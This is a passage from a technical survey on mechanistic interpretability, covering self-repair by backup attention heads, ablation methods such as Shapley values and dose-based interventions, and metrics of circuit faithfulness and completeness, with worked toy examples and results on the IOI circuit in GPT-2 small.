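The Shapley values add up to the logit of 0.6, unlike the single-ablation losses. Shapley values split each interaction equally between its members, so H gets half of the 0.7 that single ablation misses, and the backup gets credit even though it writes nothing in the intact model. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, prove more generally that scores from removing one part at a time cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case.

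*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) explains that the formula also guarantees a score of zero for a component that adds nothing to any combination. A component that helps in some combinations and harms in others can also score zero, because its effects can cancel out in the average.

Averaging discards information needed to find backups, namely how a component's effect depends on other components. The toy backup's value of 0.15 doesn't show that it depends on H, because a component that always adds 0.15 would get the same value. Many of the combinations also damage the model so heavily that its behaviour may have little to do with the intact model's.

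Exact calculation is infeasible for most models, since 144 heads have about $2\times10^{43}$ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders, skip combinations where the network has already stopped working, and focus on components whose rank is still uncertain. In an image classifier with 17,216 filters, removing the 10 with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. For language models, *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) estimates values for all 704 heads of TinyLlama from pairwise terms. A pairwise approximation would miss the two toy backups that can substitute for each other, because their interaction with H involves three components.

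### Overdetermined and pre-empted causes

Philosophers have long known that asking what would have happened without an event can miss real causes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies two of their standard cases to neural networks. In the first, called overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so the bottle still breaks if one of them doesn't throw, and neither throw seems to matter. In the second, called pre-emption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives.

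Mueller classes backup heads as a case of pre-emption because the first component prevents the second from having an effect, and concludes that ordinary ablation finds the first but not the second. This holds only if the backup is incomplete. If the backup fully compensated for the first component, ordinary ablation would find neither. The name movers are an intermediate case, because the loss from ablating them together is small enough that a strict threshold could exclude them.

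With pre-emption, a researcher who has found the first component can ablate it and see which others become important, which is how conditional co-ablation works. The researcher has no such starting point with overdetermination, because neither component stands out.

It is less clear how often overdetermination occurs. When Mueller wrote in 2024, nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model, and he noted that components usually add to each other's effects, which leaves each one detectable. Edin and colleagues later came close to demonstrating it with pairs of attention scores, where ablating both had a larger effect than the sum of ablating each alone. However, those scores belong to positions competing within one head, and the two MLPs in the year task overlap only partly.

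Mueller argues that missing even a few components matters, because if models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the omissions will be systematic and whole types of computation could go unnoticed. He recommends using varied prompts and keeping a component if either noising or denoising shows an effect. In the IOI circuit, that rule would keep both the name-mover-like backups and most of the heads that denoising misses. It would still miss a component that is neither necessary in the clean run nor sufficient in the corrupted one, such as one of two interchangeable heads that pass on a signal like G's. Finding such components requires ablating several at once. GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible sets of three heads, and far more sets of eleven, which is the number of name movers and documented backups combined.

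## Does ablation trigger the compensation, or was it already there?

A later component may compensate for an ablation by switching on only when the earlier component's output disappears. Alternatively, it may always oppose that output, by an amount that shrinks as the output shrinks, so that ablation only removes opposition that already existed. Which of these happens determines what a correction should remove. Freezing a response that appears only after a complete loss brings the score closer to the earlier component's effect in the intact model, because that response plays no part in ordinary predictions. But a response that operates in the intact model is part of the earlier component's normal effect, so freezing it leaves that part out of the score.

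### Why one deletion cannot tell them apart

Suppose we gradually reduce the output of head H in the toy example. The eraser always cancels 40% of what H writes. The table compares two possible backups. One switches on only when H outputs nothing, and the other supplies 0.3 times the missing share of H's output.

| H's output | Eraser | Switched-on backup | Logit | Graded backup | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
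| 1.00 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.525 |
| 0.50 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Deleting H lowers the logit by 0.3 in both cases. With the graded backup, smaller reductions in H lower the logit proportionally less, so the deletion score describes H's effect at every strength. With the switched-on backup, the logit falls twice as fast until H is nearly gone, then rises at the last step, when the backup switches on. The deletion score is therefore only half of H's net contribution of 0.6.

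The graded backup also writes nothing in the intact model, so a component can already be responding to H there without visibly opposing it in the logits.

### Earlier evidence for both readings

The negative name movers fit the released-opposition reading. In *Copy Suppression*, they accounted for 39% of the rise in later heads' contributions after the name movers were ablated. The paper also analyzed the weights connecting name movers to later heads and found that when the name movers copy a name, negative heads tend to attend to it more and backup heads less. Removing the name movers' output should reverse both tendencies, so even the backups seem to respond to an influence that exists before any ablation. The weights don't show whether that response is gradual or has a threshold.

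Rushing and Nanda propose that ablating one head may switch on another. An early head may perform a task and write a signal that the task is complete. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal is missing, and a later head that can do the same task performs it. They found support for this when they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names.

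However, a completion signal could itself be gradual. Rushing and Nanda also added a head's output to the residual stream that the same head reads. For head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium, this reduced the head's direct effect roughly in proportion to the amount added. For some other heads, the direct effect increased instead. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

### Ablation as a dose

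In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that it does have one, a fixed response that is present before any ablation. To test this, they vary the strength of the intervention. If a component's activations are $a(x)$ on a prompt and $a(x')$ on its opposite-answer partner, the midpoint and contrast are

$$m=\frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2},\qquad \Delta=a(x')-a(x).$$

Setting the activation to any value $v$ then corresponds to a dose of

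$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 swaps in the partner's value, a full reversal.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. For the true statement, $m=2$ and $\Delta=-2$, so zero ablation has a dose of $2(2-0)/(-2)=-2$, which goes past full reversal. For the false statement, $\Delta=+2$, so the same ablation has a dose of $+2$ and exaggerates the original signal.

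| Replacement value | Dose on true statement | Dose on false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | +1 | +1 |
| 2.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 (midpoint) | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's activation | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | −2 | +2 |

A constant replacement always gives the two prompts equal and opposite doses, so if later components respond linearly, their average response over the pair is the same whichever constant the researcher picks. The choice still matters for individual prompts, and for doses large enough that the response is no longer linear.

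Mean ablation can produce very large doses when the two activations are close together. If they are 2.6 and 2.4 and the dataset average is 2, the dose on the first prompt is −5. The largest dose Ahmad and colleagues measured had a magnitude of 5.1. For mean ablation of two IOI name movers, the typical dose was close to zero, but individual doses fell outside −1 to +1 on 8% of prompt pairs for head 9.9 and 40% for head 9.6.

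Resample ablation gives a dose near +1 when the replacement comes from a prompt with the same answer, and near −1 when it comes from a prompt with the opposite answer. Each token receives a different dose, which may explain some of the variation in self-repair between tokens. Ahmad and colleagues have not tested this explanation on ordinary text.

### Measuring a later component at each dose

Their experiment nests one intervention inside another. They call the neurons that mainly determine the answer the core, and measure each later component as follows:

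1. Set the core to dose $\lambda$ on the prompt, and to the same dose on its partner.
2. Record the later component's activation on the partner prompt in this altered model.
3. Put that activation into the altered run on the original prompt, and measure how much the score of the right answer falls.

The score is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. The component's contribution at that dose is how much the score falls, which is negative if the component was lowering the score. Unlike a direct effect, this contribution includes influence that passes through other components.

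The proposed law is a straight line:

$$\text{contribution}=\text{own}+\gamma\times\lambda.$$

At a dose of 0, the core has the same value on both prompts, so "own" is what the component contributes using information from other routes. The slope $\gamma$ measures how the component responds to the core. The paper calls a component with a negative slope a counterweight, meaning that it contributes more to the right answer as the core's signal weakens. A component with a positive slope passes the signal on.

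Neuron 13033 in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B has an average "own" value of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. The line predicts a contribution of −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 at the midpoint and −0.63 at full reversal. The measured values at the ends were about −2.9 and −0.5. So, up to full reversal, this neuron compensates by opposing the right answer less, not by supporting it.

### Results on the true/false task

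Ahmad and colleagues ran the true/false task described earlier on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

They then measured 81 later directions, mostly single MLP neurons but also parts of attention heads. They found a reliable slope for 68, of which 52 opposed the core's signal and 16 reinforced it. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance.

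They fitted the lines using doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. The typical error was 9% of a direction's range. Rescaling accounts for little of this response, at most 4.5% where they checked.

Directions whose input weights more closely matched what the core writes also tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. This supports the claim that the connection exists before the intervention, but it does not show that the response is gradual, because a backup with a threshold also has to read the core's output.

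### The test on the IOI heads

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. The paired prompts had the two names swapped. They tested ten heads in later layers, and seven followed the line, all with negative slopes.

| Head | Role | Slope | Follows the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
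| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Backup | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No |

The role labels come from the paper, and head 11.6 is not among the eight documented backups. Head 10.7, already known to suppress the name movers' prediction, has by far the largest value in the table. Heads 11.2 and 10.2 come next, and their contributions also rose the most of any backups when the name movers were resample-ablated.

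Heads 10.6 and 10.1, which behave much like name movers, showed no clear response. Head 11.10's response was curved, apparently because it depends on head 10.7. With head 10.7 set to the same dose as the core, the line explained 97% of the variance in head 11.10's response, up from 41%.

### Does a straight line rule out a switch?

The new doses lie between the fitted ones, so predicting them shows that the response is smooth but doesn't establish that it is exactly linear. A quadratic fitted to the same three doses had about a sixth of the line's error, measured as squared deviations relative to measurement noise. But the curvature was small, and including it hardly changed the slopes.

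The comparison between paired prompts can also make a bent response look straight. Take the neuron with activations of 3 and 1 again, and suppose that a later neuron writes nothing while the first neuron's activation $u$ is above 2, and writes $2-u$ when it falls below 2. On the true statement, this later neuron is dormant until the dose drops below zero. At dose $\lambda$, the first neuron's activation is $2+\lambda$ on the true statement and $2-\lambda$ on the false one. If each unit the later neuron writes adds one logit in favour of "true", its measured contribution on the true statement is

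$$\max(0,-\lambda)-\max(0,\lambda)=-\lambda .$$

This is a perfectly straight line with a slope of −1, although the neuron switches on partway through.

If the later neuron instead started writing only when $u$ fell below 1.5, the line's error at the half doses would be 25% of the range, compared with the typical 9%. The results are thus evidence against many sharp thresholds, but not against one near the midpoint. The IOI test avoids this problem because its replacement activation came from the unaltered run on the partner prompt.

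At the midpoint, a dose of 0, name mover 9.9 still writes a blend of what it writes for "Mary" and for "John", so its output still indicates that it has copied names. A backup that activates only when no name has been copied would therefore stay inactive at every dose from −1 to +1. Zero ablation could activate it, but the dose for zero ablation may fall outside that range, and only 10 of the 68 directions stayed on their lines beyond full reversal.

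Truly dormant backups, components that barely respond in the intact model but become active under ablation, therefore remain possible. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not rule them out, and the proof in the previous section shows why measurements on the intact model could miss them.

The evidence is also narrow, because the main experiment covers one task and one token position. The researchers chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake", so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about components in general. Released opposition is well supported for the strongest responders they tested, including head 10.7, but it is less convincing as a complete explanation of self-repair, especially for the backups that copy names.

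### Controlling for the size of the disturbance

A larger intervention also disturbs the model more, whatever information it removes. A researcher can measure how much of an ablation's effect comes from this disturbance by adding a perturbation of the same size that is unrelated to what the component computed.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, did this for image classifiers. MambaVision combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process image patches in sequence. For each block, they calculated the change that mean ablation would make, then randomly reordered its entries. The reordered change had the same length and was applied at the same place, but it no longer matched the block's computation. In a second control, they flipped the signs of random entries.

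On 50,000 images, ablating a single block in the smallest MambaVision model lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points. The shuffled version lowered it by almost the same amount, with an average difference of 0.016 points. Most of the loss came from disturbing the model at that point, so the ablation score alone would overstate how much the block's information mattered.

Comparing ablations with their controls can reveal when information matters. In DeiT-Small, an attention-only image model, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their controls. The differences in MambaVision are small partly because ablating any one of its blocks does so little damage. Relative to total damage, information affected accuracy about as much in MambaVision as in Swin-T, which is attention-based like DeiT-Small.

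Ablating several blocks together gave a different result. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the smallest MambaVision model lost. The controls reorder every block within a stage of the network in the same way, so that the changes to different blocks stay aligned.

| Blocks | Sum of single losses | Joint loss | Joint loss with shuffled controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Mamba | 1.1 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
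| 6 attention | 3.0 | 20.6 | 7.8 |

The joint losses are far larger than the sums of the individual losses, and disturbance size explains only part of the excess. So the blocks seem to carry information that other blocks can replace until the whole group is missing. But this doesn't show whether the remaining blocks start compensating after the ablation or were already contributing, and the result may not hold for language models.

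### Choosing the least misleading replacement

The replacement value can itself cause damage. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes deletion, which removes information about the input, from spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Replacing a name mover's output with its output on a sentence about Alice does both, because it removes "Mary" and adds "Alice".

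Their method, optimal ablation, uses whichever constant does least harm on average:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb E_x\big[\mathcal L(M(x;\,a),\,M(x))\big].$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M(x;a)$ is its prediction with the component set to $a$, and $\mathcal L$ measures the difference between them. The researchers start from the component's average output and adjust it by gradient descent. They prove that no other replacement chosen independently of the input gives a smaller average loss.

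On the IOI task, the loss from optimal ablation for the median attention head or MLP layer was 33% of the loss from mean ablation, 18% of that from resample ablation and 11% of that from zero ablation. Li and Janson attribute the extra loss from the other methods to spoofing, since the optimal constant removes just as much information about the input as those methods do.

This makes optimal ablation a better measure of whether the model needs a component, but it does not correct for self-repair. The method searches for the constant that lets the rest of the model perform best without the component, and backups may contribute to that performance. The search could even favour a constant because it activates the backups. The resulting score could therefore understate a name mover's contribution more than mean ablation does.

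### Reporting a slope

A researcher can learn more by varying the strength of an intervention than by deleting a component once. A practical version has five steps:

1. Build prompt pairs that differ only in the feature of interest, and leave out pairs whose activations are nearly equal.
2. Set the component to doses of +1, +0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1.
3. At each dose, record the model's overall score and each later component's direct effect.
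4. Report the slopes, with their uncertainty and any curvature.
5. Repeat with random perturbations of the same size, and compare the results with an ordinary deletion.

Recording each later component on the original prompt alone, without subtracting its value on the partner, keeps thresholds visible.

In the first table of this section, reducing H by a quarter gives an overall slope of 0.6 with the switched-on backup and 0.3 with the graded one. Deletion gives 0.3 for both. A slope much steeper than the deletion score suggests that something switches on near the end of the reduction. It could also mean that the model's response flattens outside the natural range, so the researcher should freeze the suspected backup to check it directly.

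The overall slope does not recover the 1.0 that H writes, because the eraser responds at every dose, so the researcher still needs H's direct effect to find that value. The method also takes several runs per component and requires matched prompts, which ordinary text rarely provides. Without matched prompts, a researcher can scale the component's output down in steps, as in the toy example, but the component may never produce the smallest values on real text.

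## When can a circuit be called complete?

A "complete" circuit can mean one that contains every component that contributes to the behaviour in the intact model, or one that responds to damage as the model does. When a model self-repairs, a circuit can meet the first definition but not the second, because it can include everything that is active on ordinary prompts and still leave out the components that take over when one of its parts is missing.

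### Faithfulness and completeness

Wang and colleagues define both criteria through one quantity, $F(C)$, the average logit difference when only the components in $C$ work and everything outside is ablated. If $M$ is the full model, the faithfulness gap is

$$|F(M)-F(C)| .$$

For the 26-head IOI circuit the gap is 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, which is where the figure of 87% comes from.

A small gap doesn't show that the circuit is the whole mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical chains of components and either one is enough to produce the answer. A circuit containing one chain has a gap of zero but describes only half of the mechanism. The completeness criterion therefore requires the incompleteness score

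$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

to be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit, where $\setminus K$ means that the researcher also ablates $K$. If $K$ is the chain inside the circuit, the circuit stops working while the model still answers through the other chain, so the score is large. When $K$ is empty, the formula gives the faithfulness gap, so a complete circuit must also be faithful.

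Wang and colleagues add a minimality criterion to exclude components that do nothing. For each component $v$, there must be some $K$ for which $|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$ is large. A backup can meet this condition because $K$ may include the name movers.

All three formulas compare averages, so errors in opposite directions on different prompts can cancel. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* argues more generally that the criteria sound reasonable in words but can give counterintuitive results when written as formulas.

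### A faithful circuit that responds differently to damage

In the toy example, H writes 1.0, the eraser cancels 0.4 of it, and the backup writes 0.3 only when H is missing. The full model's logit is 0.6, which falls to 0.3 without H. The table applies the formulas to four possible circuits.

| Circuit | Logit | Logit without H | Faithfulness gap | Incompleteness for K = {H} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
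| H | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| H, eraser | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| H, backup | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| H, eraser, backup | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit made of H and the eraser contains every component that writes anything in the intact model, and it reproduces the model's logit exactly. But ablating H lowers the circuit's logit to 0 and the model's only to 0.3.

Whether omitting the backup is a fault depends on what the circuit is for. H and the eraser are enough to explain why the model gave its answer on an ordinary prompt, but predicting the effect of editing or deleting H also requires the backup.

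The third row shows why a single choice of $K$ is not enough. The circuit of H and the backup matches the model exactly when H is removed, but it overstates the logit when H is present.

### How the IOI circuit performed

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets, each class of heads as a whole, and ten subsets that a greedy search built head by head to maximize the score. The random subsets and the classes all gave small scores. The greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues left interpreting them to future work.

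They also tested a simpler circuit with no backup or negative name movers and fewer of the early heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it looks better by faithfulness alone. But when random subsets or whole classes of heads were removed, the model did much better than the simpler circuit, which showed that the circuit was incomplete. Under the greedy search, both circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores, so adding the backups fixed the failures that were easy to find but not the worst ones.

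Gong and colleagues narrow the test to one set, the three name movers $S$. They compare how much the circuit and the model each lose when $S$ is ablated:

$$r(C)=F(C)-F(C\setminus S),\qquad D(C)=|r(M)-r(C)| .$$

For a toy circuit containing only H, the score $D$ measures the self-repair that the circuit fails to reproduce. The circuit's loss $r(C)$ is H's direct effect, 1.0, and the model's loss is the total effect, 0.3, so $D$ is 0.7, which is exactly H's self-repair.

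For the IOI task, Gong and colleagues started from a primary circuit without the backups, then added eight heads chosen in different ways. The table gives the incompleteness scores and the results of two other tests of the added heads. In the knockout test, they ablated the added heads together with the name movers and compared the result with ablating the name movers and the documented backups. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of output probabilities are. The last column gives the further loss from freezing the added heads after ablating the name movers.

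| Heads added | Incompleteness D | Knockout mismatch, logit difference | Knockout mismatch, KL | Further loss when frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (primary circuit) | 0.47 ± 0.03 | | | |
| Documented backups | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Top eight by conditional co-ablation | 0.24 ± 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Top eight by effect after ablation | 0.18 ± 0.03 | 1.71 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Random heads | 0.50 ± 0.07 | 1.24 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

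Even the documented circuit leaves a gap of 0.30, which fits the earlier finding that the documented backups supply only about half of the compensation for the name movers. Conditional co-ablation selects heads by how much their effect grows once the name movers are removed, and these heads reduce the gap to 0.24. This reduction is not much larger than the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that these heads complete the circuit better than the documented ones.

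### A low incompleteness score from the wrong heads

The lowest score in the table, 0.18, comes from heads that do almost none of the repair. Gong and colleagues chose them by the size of their effect after the name movers were ablated, without subtracting their earlier effect. Freezing these heads causes a loss of only 0.03 ± 0.08, so they do nearly the same thing after the ablation as before it. Knocking them out also matches the documented knockout less closely than knocking out a random group does, at least on the logit difference.

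Such a circuit can score well because $D$ compares only two numbers. Adding heads with large effects of any kind changes how much the circuit's performance drops when the name movers are removed, and that drop can come close to the model's for reasons unrelated to repair. $D$ also takes an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether the circuit's drop is too large or too small.

Gong and colleagues conclude that a completeness score should come with a test of which heads produce the behavior. Their own selection of heads passes this test only in part. Its KL mismatch is 0.17, much lower than the 0.47 for random heads, but its logit-difference mismatch is 0.99, not far below the 1.24 for random heads.

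They repeated the completion test for induction heads in eight other models from six families. Their selection beat a random one of the same size in all eight models, and in five it also beat the obvious alternative, which was to add the model's next induction heads.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

The two-chain example suggests a more systematic way to see what a circuit search will miss. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit as a combination of three kinds of gate, defined by how a component combines its inputs. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them.

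The toy model for each gate is a one-layer transformer with two heads. For the AND and OR gates, both heads output 1. If $x$ is the sum of the two outputs, the AND gate computes $\max(0,\,x-1)$ and the OR gate computes $1-\max(0,\,1-x)$. For the ADDER gate, the heads output 1 and 1.5, and the gate outputs their sum. The table gives the effect of removing one head while the other works (noising) and of restoring one while the other is missing (denoising).

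| Gate | Output with both heads | Drop when one is removed | Gain when one is restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 1 or 1.5 |

Noising therefore finds all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates but not those of OR gates, and most circuit searches use noising. What they recover from an OR gate depends on the algorithm:

- A greedy search removes one input, sees no change and discards it. The other input is now essential, so the search keeps it. The order of the search decides which input survives.
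- A gradient method such as edge attribution patching scores each input while the other is intact, so it finds neither.
- A method that learns which connections to keep needs one input to stay faithful and drops the other to save space. The random starting values decide which.

The smallest faithful circuit therefore contains only one input from each OR gate, so a search that rewards both faithfulness and small size will tend to produce incomplete circuits.

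Chen and colleagues propose running both noising and denoising interventions and choosing the connections that score well on the two combined. Comparing the separate results also identifies the type of gate each connection belongs to. A connection found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER gate. This sorting is reliable only if the two searches return about the same number of connections.

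They tested the combination with one algorithm of each type on GPT-2 small, using three tasks and circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. To measure completeness, they removed the circuit from the model and counted it as more complete if performance fell further, which differs from the measure above. By their measure, the combined circuits were more complete than circuits from noising alone, and the gap was largest for the gradient method.

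The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. On the IOI task, with 1,000 connections per circuit, the average number of connections that differed between two circuits fell by 22 for the greedy search, 5 for the gradient method and 90 for the learned method. Two circuits of this size can differ by up to 2,000 connections, so the improvement is modest. Faithfulness was about the same as with noising alone, except that it improved for the gradient method. Chen and colleagues accept that the value of their approach is therefore mainly theoretical.

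In the recovered IOI circuits, OR gates mostly combine heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. We would expect this redundancy if a class of heads contains spares.

Self-repair does not always fit the definition of an OR gate. Denoising restores a component's clean-run output, and a fully dormant backup writes nothing in that run, so the combined method would miss it. The method can find partly active backups, like those in GPT-2 small, and redundant paths that are all active at once.

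*Sparse Transformer* (2026) suggests how often small circuits leave out redundant pathways. It extracted circuits for 16 story prompts from a small model built for interpretability research. With 20 neurons, 14 of the 16 circuits reproduced at least 95% of the model's probability for the right word. Ablating the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. In some of the others, redundant pathways still supported the right word.

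### When removing every head does less harm than removing the circuit

Measuring completeness by the damage from removal is also unreliable, because ablating a circuit can do more damage than ablating every head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues resample-ablated groups of heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompts. Ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The circuit ablation lowered it more on 860 of the prompts. Shi and colleagues had reported a similar result in 2024 for connections instead of heads.

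The 118 heads outside the circuit explain this. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so on balance they help. But once the circuit is ablated, ablating them too raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they are then pushing the model towards the wrong name. This is the opposite of self-repair, because the rest of the model makes the damage worse. Ablating the circuit therefore does not isolate what it contributed.

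A definition that rewards damage would rate the 26 heads as more complete than the entire set of 144. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) avoids this by asking whether ablating the circuit gives the same result as ablating the whole model. It scores both tests with the same normalised formula as the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, so the ideal is 1 for the circuit alone and 0 for the model without the circuit. With the figures above, the IOI circuit scores

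$$\frac{3.68-1.44}{3.68}=0.61,\qquad \frac{3.68-4.75}{3.68}=-0.29 .$$

The negative value shows that the removal overshoots.

The faithfulness gap depends on context in the same way. The gap of 1.44 measures the outside heads' effect while the circuit is working. Without the circuit, their effect has the opposite sign. A gap near zero could also come from outside heads whose effects cancel while the circuit is present. A comment on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes how a search over which parts to ablate can reach almost any target score with very few parts left, by removing many parts that matter but whose effects cancel each other.

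### Faithfulness scores depend on the method

The gap of 1.44 is about three times the 0.46 that Wang and colleagues reported for the same 26 heads. The experiments differ in at least two ways. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and counted each head as part of the circuit only at specified token positions, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues took replacement activations from single prompts and treated all positions alike.

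Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied this kind of sensitivity. They list six choices involved in any such test: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, what to replace the activations with, which token positions to include, whether to noise or denoise, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. The seven earlier works they reviewed each used a different combination.

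The post *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* reproduces the IOI circuit's published faithfulness score of 87% by ablating the heads outside the circuit. But Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections, and ablating the connections outside it gives nearly 150%. Ablating heads leaves in place some connections that the circuit excludes, such as those directly from previous-token heads to name movers. The 87% also depends on averaging over only about four prompts to get the replacement values, and larger samples give higher scores. Scores on individual prompts vary enormously, with some above 10,000%.

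Miller and colleagues recommend matching the test to the claim, so a circuit described by its connections should be tested on connections. Other choices about how to ablate have no right answer in general, because the ablation partly defines the task. With zero ablation, an IOI circuit must include whatever makes the model expect a name, while mean ablation over similar prompts tests only the choice between names. A reader of the post replied that a clear enough question has a correct kind of ablation, and a writer of the post agreed that this was the point.

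Later work mostly measures this dependence. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varies several search settings together, finds many different IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, and calls for routine reporting of stability. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests fixed sets of heads by removing them and by patching in two directions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

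*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that mean ablation led to much more complete circuits than activation patching. Patching made good scores easier to get, but the circuits it produced were less satisfying on inspection.

### Does uneven importance make self-repair harmless?

Rushing and Nanda give a reason not to worry too much about self-repair when looking for circuits. A circuit search only has to decide whether each component is important, not measure its exact importance. A few components matter far more than the rest, and repair on general text is usually incomplete, so even a large percentage error in estimated importance should leave the same components ranked highest.

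Suppose a search keeps every component whose ablation lowers the logit by at least 0.1, and later components restore 70% of each direct effect. A component with a direct effect of 2.0 still scores 0.6 and is kept, while one with a direct effect of 0.01 would be excluded even without self-repair. The search wrongly excludes only components with direct effects between 0.1 and about 0.33, and there may be few of these if importance is very uneven.

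Rushing and Nanda state two exceptions. Components near the cut-off can end up on the wrong side of it, particularly if some receive much more repair than others. Repair can also be complete or even excessive on a narrow set of prompts. In the example, if repair restored 97% instead of 70%, the largest component's score would fall to 0.06 and the component would be excluded.

The second exception matters a great deal because researchers usually look for circuits on narrow tasks. The IOI results partly support the argument. Name mover 9.9 still ranks 12th under noising, so a search that keeps 26 heads would include it. But head 9.6 ranks third from last, so a search for heads that help the answer would discard it.

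The argument from uneven importance is also limited to components that are active in the intact model, so it gives no reason to expect that a search will find dormant backups. It gives some support to the claim that a circuit contains the main active components, but almost none to the claim that the circuit responds to damage as the model does.

### A search that found no backup circuit

Some behaviours may have no backup. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models choose between a person and a thing when completing a sentence. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a noun such as "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one such as "storm". They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, and for each model kept the smallest circuit that restored at least 85% of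 the difference between the two kinds of prompt. That circuit used 1.74% of the connections in Qwen and 7% to 13% in the other models.

They then removed each circuit and ran the same search on what was left. If a compact backup existed, the new search should have found it. The table gives the highest share of the behaviour that any new circuit restored, after removing either the whole circuit or only its 20 top-ranked connections.

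| Model | Whole circuit removed | Top 20 connections removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.007% | 5.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.003% | 1.6% |

The top 20 connections are unusually important. Removing them left less than 6% of the behaviour in every model, while the most damaging alternative group of 20 left at least 58%.

Punzo and colleagues note that this result doesn't rule out a backup that is spread over many more connections, or one that appears only with a different measure of success or different prompts. The search also relies on approximate gradient scores, and they used only prompts that the models completed correctly.

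The position of the removed connections is another reason for caution. One of the highest-scoring connections runs from the input to the first MLP, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. Cutting it probably deprives any backup of the information it would need, much as ablating the S-inhibition heads in the IOI task disables the backups along with the name movers. A test closer to ablating the name movers alone would remove only the late MLPs that write the answer, then check whether other components take over. The result is good evidence that these models have no second route around the early connections, but weaker evidence that nothing can replace the later ones.

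### What a completeness claim should state

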